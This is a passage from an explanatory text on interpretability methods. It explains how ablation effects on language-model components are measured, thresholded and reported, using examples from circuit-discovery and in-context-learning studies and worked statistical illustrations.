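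Within one task and one model, all three calculations rank components in the same order, because each divides the drop by a constant, but they can give different rankings when a researcher compares tasks. In *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how language models pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. They zeroed a set of attention heads, which they call denoising heads, in Llama 3.2-1B and measured accuracy on six text-classification datasets. The label that the model had to give appeared among the examples in some prompts but not in others.

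| Right label among the examples | Intact model | Denoising heads removed | Random heads removed | Drop in points | Drop as share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 73.40% | 56.52% | 69.02% | 16.9 | 23% |
| No | 14.54% | 1.06% | 10.65% | 13.5 | 93% |

The heads matter slightly more when the label is present if the effect is measured in points, but four times as much when it is absent if the effect is measured as a share of the baseline. The share is probably more useful here, because it shows that the model can hardly do the task without these heads. Chance is close to zero, since the model could answer with any token in its vocabulary.

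Shares become unstable when the baseline is low. On a two-choice task, a fall from 52% to 51% removes half of the performance above chance. The baseline of 14.54% is an average over datasets that range from 0% to 44.92%. The highest figure comes from a set of film reviews, which accounts for more than half of the 13.5-point drop. If researchers report the accuracy before and after ablation and the chance level for each dataset, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

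### Cut-offs in published work

Automated circuit discovery applies a cut-off to every connection it tests. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It replaces what each connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection permanently if

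KL without the connection − KL with it < τ

Each KL divergence compares the current circuit with the full model, and the researcher chooses τ.

Conmy and colleagues tried two thresholds on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The full model has 1,377 connections and an average logit difference of 0.48.

| Threshold τ | Connections kept | KL divergence from the full model | Average logit difference |
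|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

Head 1.2 belongs to the larger circuit but not to the smaller one. The threshold, τ, also determines whether ACDC includes the negative heads in GPT-2 small. With τ = 0.0575, it found nine heads for the Mary and John task but neither of the two negative heads. Wang and colleagues had already identified all nine. With τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 of 32,923 connections, including some to the negative heads and some to heads outside the published circuit. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is very sensitive to such settings. They compared it with other algorithms over a range of thresholds, but they had to choose a single value for each circuit they drew.

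The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total damage. Since the divergence starts at zero, the circuit's final divergence is the sum of the changes from all the deletions. Deleting 1,343 connections could add almost 128 if each added just under 0.095. The actual total was 1.2, but the resulting circuit preferred a wrong completion on average.

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained small language models under a constraint that favoured the k most relevant units, to test whether this would make the models easier to interpret. They fixed τ at 0.03 for all their models, partly for display and partly to standardise the evaluation. The Mary and John circuit had 79 connections in an ordinary model and 30 in the two best constrained models, a reduction of 62%.

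A comparison at one threshold can be misleading if one of the models has many effects just below it. Imagine two models with 100 connections each:

| | Effects of the connections | Kept at τ = 0.03 | Kept at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 of 0.04, 40 of 0.001 | 60 | 60 |
| Model Y | 30 of 0.04, 70 of 0.02 | 30 | 100 |

Model Y has the simpler circuit at one threshold and the more complex circuit at the other. All eight constrained models in Ferrao and colleagues' experiment had fewer than 79 connections, so the direction of their result may well be right. But the counts don't fall steadily as the constraint tightens. When each layer applied the constraint separately, they were 36, 30, 54 and 36 for k = 8, 4, 2 and 1. Results at several thresholds would show how much of the reduction depends on the choice of 0.03. (Ferrao and colleagues also write that a lower τ gives a sparser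 circuit, which is the reverse of how ACDC works.)

Cho and colleagues classified a head as a denoising head if removing it lowered covariance flux, rather than accuracy, by more than 5% of its original value. To calculate covariance flux, they trained a filter that keeps a few task-related directions in a layer's activations, then divided the total variance of the activations after the filter by the total variance before it. They used a 3.5% cut-off for a chart of where such heads occur.

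Cho and colleagues tested the rule by varying the cut-off on one model and one dataset. At any cut-off between 0 and 20%, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random heads. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter as a group in that setting, but it doesn't settle which heads belong to the group, since a head that lowers the ratio by 10% qualifies under a 5% cut-off but not under a 20% one. They accept this, and explain that they wanted a set of prominent heads rather than a complete list.

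The same 5% cut-off also selects heads of very different importance in different models. With the right label among the examples, removing the selected heads reduced performance by 16.9 points in Llama 3.2-1B but by only 1.3 points in Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct, where removing random heads reduced it by 0.8. This may be partly because Cho and colleagues searched only half of the Qwen model's layers.

### Looking for a natural gap

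A cut-off would be less arbitrary if effect sizes fell into separate clusters with few components in between. The microprocessor that ran video games came close to this, because disabling a single transistor usually either stopped every game or had no effect. If effect sizes in a neural network had such a gap, moving the cut-off within it would not change which components pass.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds for ACDC in their study of copying, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, so each was about 2.5 times the next. Moving one step up or down from their chosen threshold changed the size of the circuit by a factor of about 2 to 3, which means the number of connections that passed grew roughly as fast as the threshold fell. We would expect this if effect sizes were spread smoothly, with many more small ones than large ones. If the chosen threshold had been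 in the middle of a wide gap between effect sizes, the circuit would have stayed about the same size.

This evidence is indirect because ACDC measures the effect of a connection after deleting others, which may differ from the effect in the intact model. Other tasks may also have gaps that this one lacks. Plotting all the effect sizes in order is an easy way to check for a gap. But even a clear gap would not justify the three labels, because the backup B2 and the unused correlate C in the XOR network both have an effect of exactly zero and so would be on the same side of any gap.

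### Sampling error

A measured drop is also only an estimate from a limited number of prompts. Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 two-choice questions correctly. After an ablation, it gets 14 of those 180 wrong but answers 4 of the other 20 correctly. Accuracy falls by (14 − 4) / 200 = 5 points. If the ablation breaks b answers and fixes f answers out of n, the standard error of the drop is

SE = √(b + f − (b − f)²/n) / n

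The standard error is 2.1 points, so the 95% interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 2.1, or about 0.9 to 9.1 points. As a share of the 40 points above chance, the interval runs from 2% to 23%. With the illustrative cut-offs at 10% and 20%, the data are compatible with all three labels.

The formula relies on both runs using the same questions. If we treated 90% and 85% as results from separate samples, the interval would widen to between −1.5 and 11.5 points. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is doubtful when researchers generate them from a few templates. If the 200 questions came from 15 templates, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 1.5 times as large. The interval would then run from −1.1 to 11.1 points and include zero.

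A small test can miss a large effect, yet researchers often treat a drop that is not statistically significant as no drop at all. The table compares the 5-point drop with two 1-point drops.

| Questions | Broken | Fixed | Drop | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 4 | 5 points | 0.9 to 9.1 | 1.6 to 8.4 |
| 200 | 6 | 4 | 1 point | −2.1 to 4.1 | −1.6 to 3.6 |
| 5,000 | 150 | 100 | 1 point | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

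With 200 questions, the 1-point drop is not significant, but the true drop could easily be 4 points. To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which involves choosing a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −2 and 2. (The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) The 1-point drop fails this test with 200 questions and passes it with 5,000. With 5,000 questions, the drop is also significantly different from zero, so the ablation has a real effect that is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

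If an ablation changes no answers, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too low. With no broken answers among 200, the true breakage rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence.

The margin of an equivalence test is itself a cut-off, and researchers have to justify it. But in setting it, they state openly how large an effect they are willing to ignore, as Kousar and Zia did for MambaVision. Researchers who find no effect can also report the smallest effect they were likely to detect. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculate that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They apparently measure accuracy from 0 to 1, so this is 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

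### The same component on different inputs

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate still applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. In 2026, a data scientist new to interpretability posted a small experiment on a forum that shows how much this can matter. The prompt named four fruits and then repeated three of them, and Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat had to supply the missing one. The missing fruit was Mango in the clean prompt and Orange in the corrupted one. The data scientist then zeroed all 16 attention heads in layer 12.

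| Missing fruit | Logit of Mango minus logit of Orange, intact | Same difference without the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Mango | 9.35 | 8.66 |
| Orange | −10.72 | 0.08 |

The model kept 93% of its margin on the Mango prompt and lost all of it on the Orange prompt. The author concluded that these heads are redundant under normal conditions but necessary when the input is corrupted.

The figures also fit another explanation. The "corrupted" prompt is an ordinary prompt with a different right answer. Removing the heads may have affected both prompts in two ways. It reduced the difference between their results from 20.07 to 8.58, lowering each right answer's margin by about 5.7 units, and it shifted both results about 5.1 units towards Mango. The shift nearly cancels the loss on the Mango prompt and almost doubles it on the Orange prompt. If so, the heads supply more than half of the information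 that separates the two prompts, and the small drop on one of them is partly a coincidence. With one pair of prompts, one model and only zero ablation, we can't tell which explanation is right.

The mix of prompts in the test set can determine the label. If every prompt behaved like the Mango prompt, the average loss of margin would be 7%. If a tenth of the prompts behaved like the Orange prompt instead, it would be 17%, and if a fifth did, it would be 26%. With cut-offs at 10% and 20%, each of these averages would get a different label.

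Cho and colleagues found a similar dependence in a larger experiment. On the film reviews, removing the denoising heads lowered accuracy from 90.53% to 81.64% when the right label was among the examples, but from 44.92% to 1.27% when it was not. Removing random heads in the second case lowered accuracy to 28.01% on average, though results varied widely. Their explanation is that induction heads can copy the right label when it is in the prompt, which gives the model a second route to the answer. An average over both kinds of prompt would hide this difference, so researchers should report the effect separately for each kind of input they have reason to distinguish.

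### When a threshold is justified

Some decisions do require a threshold. Someone who prunes a model to reduce its compute must either keep each head or remove it, and a researcher who screens 32,923 connections can't study them all. They can set the threshold by weighing what they gain against what they lose. Suppose removing a head saves 0.5% of the compute, and the user would give up one point of accuracy to save 5%. Removing the head is then worthwhile if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

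This cut-off is principled, but it depends on the user's budget and is not evidence about the head's role. The user can decide to prune a head without claiming that it is spurious. The user should also test the pruned model as a whole, because the losses from removing individual heads can each be acceptable but add up to too much.

A low threshold is usually better for screening, because follow-up tests can eliminate components that passed by mistake, but researchers may never retest the ones that failed by mistake. Some backups will fail at any threshold above zero, so researchers also need a second way to find candidates, such as repeating the screen after removing the components that passed.

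Bayat Makou and colleagues show how to defend a threshold. Tuning it to one frequency band could have biased their comparison of the bands, so they chose each model's threshold using only the mixed control condition and then applied it to every condition. They considered only thresholds that no alternative beat on both circuit size and KL divergence. The choice still required judgement. The mixed-control circuits used to set the thresholds had a KL divergence of 0.24 in the smallest model and 0.50 in the largest.

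They also checked the neighbouring thresholds. Circuit size changed by a factor of 2 to 3, but how much connections from one band helped the others changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. Their conclusion that the circuits work alike therefore does not depend much on the threshold, whereas a claim about the number of connections would. Li and Subramani's results for different circuit sizes provide the same kind of check.

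When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction on new data from the same band, they also got a somewhat different circuit each time. They suggest keeping the connections selected in most runs. Reporting how often each connection was selected would be even more informative, since a majority rule gives the same label, "in the circuit", to connections selected in two of three runs and in all three.

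### A report without a label

If no decision depends on a threshold, researchers can leave out the label and report the measurements it is based on. The table gives these measurements for an invented component, head 8.3 of a 12-layer language model, with the same fall from 90% to 81% as in the opening example.

| What to report | Entry for head 8.3 |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Mean ablation of the head's output at every token position |
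| Task and inputs | Choosing between two names in 1,000 separately written prompts; chance is 50% |
| Accuracy | 90% intact, 81% ablated; 120 answers broken, 30 fixed |
| Drop, with 95% interval | 9.0 points (6.7 to 11.3), or 22.5% of accuracy above chance |
| Average logit difference | 2.4 intact, 1.6 ablated |
| Second replacement method | Resampling: drop of 11 points |
| Matched controls | Random heads from the same layer: 0.8 points on average; shuffled perturbation of equal size: 2.0 points |
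| Control task | Choosing "is" or "are": drop of 1.0 point (−0.4 to 2.4) |
| Backups | Removing heads 10.1 and 10.6 lowers the logit difference by 0.3 if head 8.3 is present and by 1.0 if it is absent |
| Kinds of input | Short prompts: 3 points; long prompts: 15 points |
| Not tested | Other backups, other control tasks, ordinary text |

These entries support the claim that removing head 8.3 lowers accuracy on these prompts by about 9 points, mostly on long prompts, and that a disturbance of the same size lowers it much less. They also show that two later heads make up for part of the loss. At least one other route exists, because the model still scores the right name 0.6 higher than the wrong one when all three heads are removed.

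The label "necessary" would leave out the two backups and the remaining route, and "redundant" would leave out the 15-point loss on long prompts. The graded claim is longer, but readers can see which measurement supports each part. If a researcher has not run one of the tests, its entry should be "not tested" and the claim should omit anything that depends on that test.
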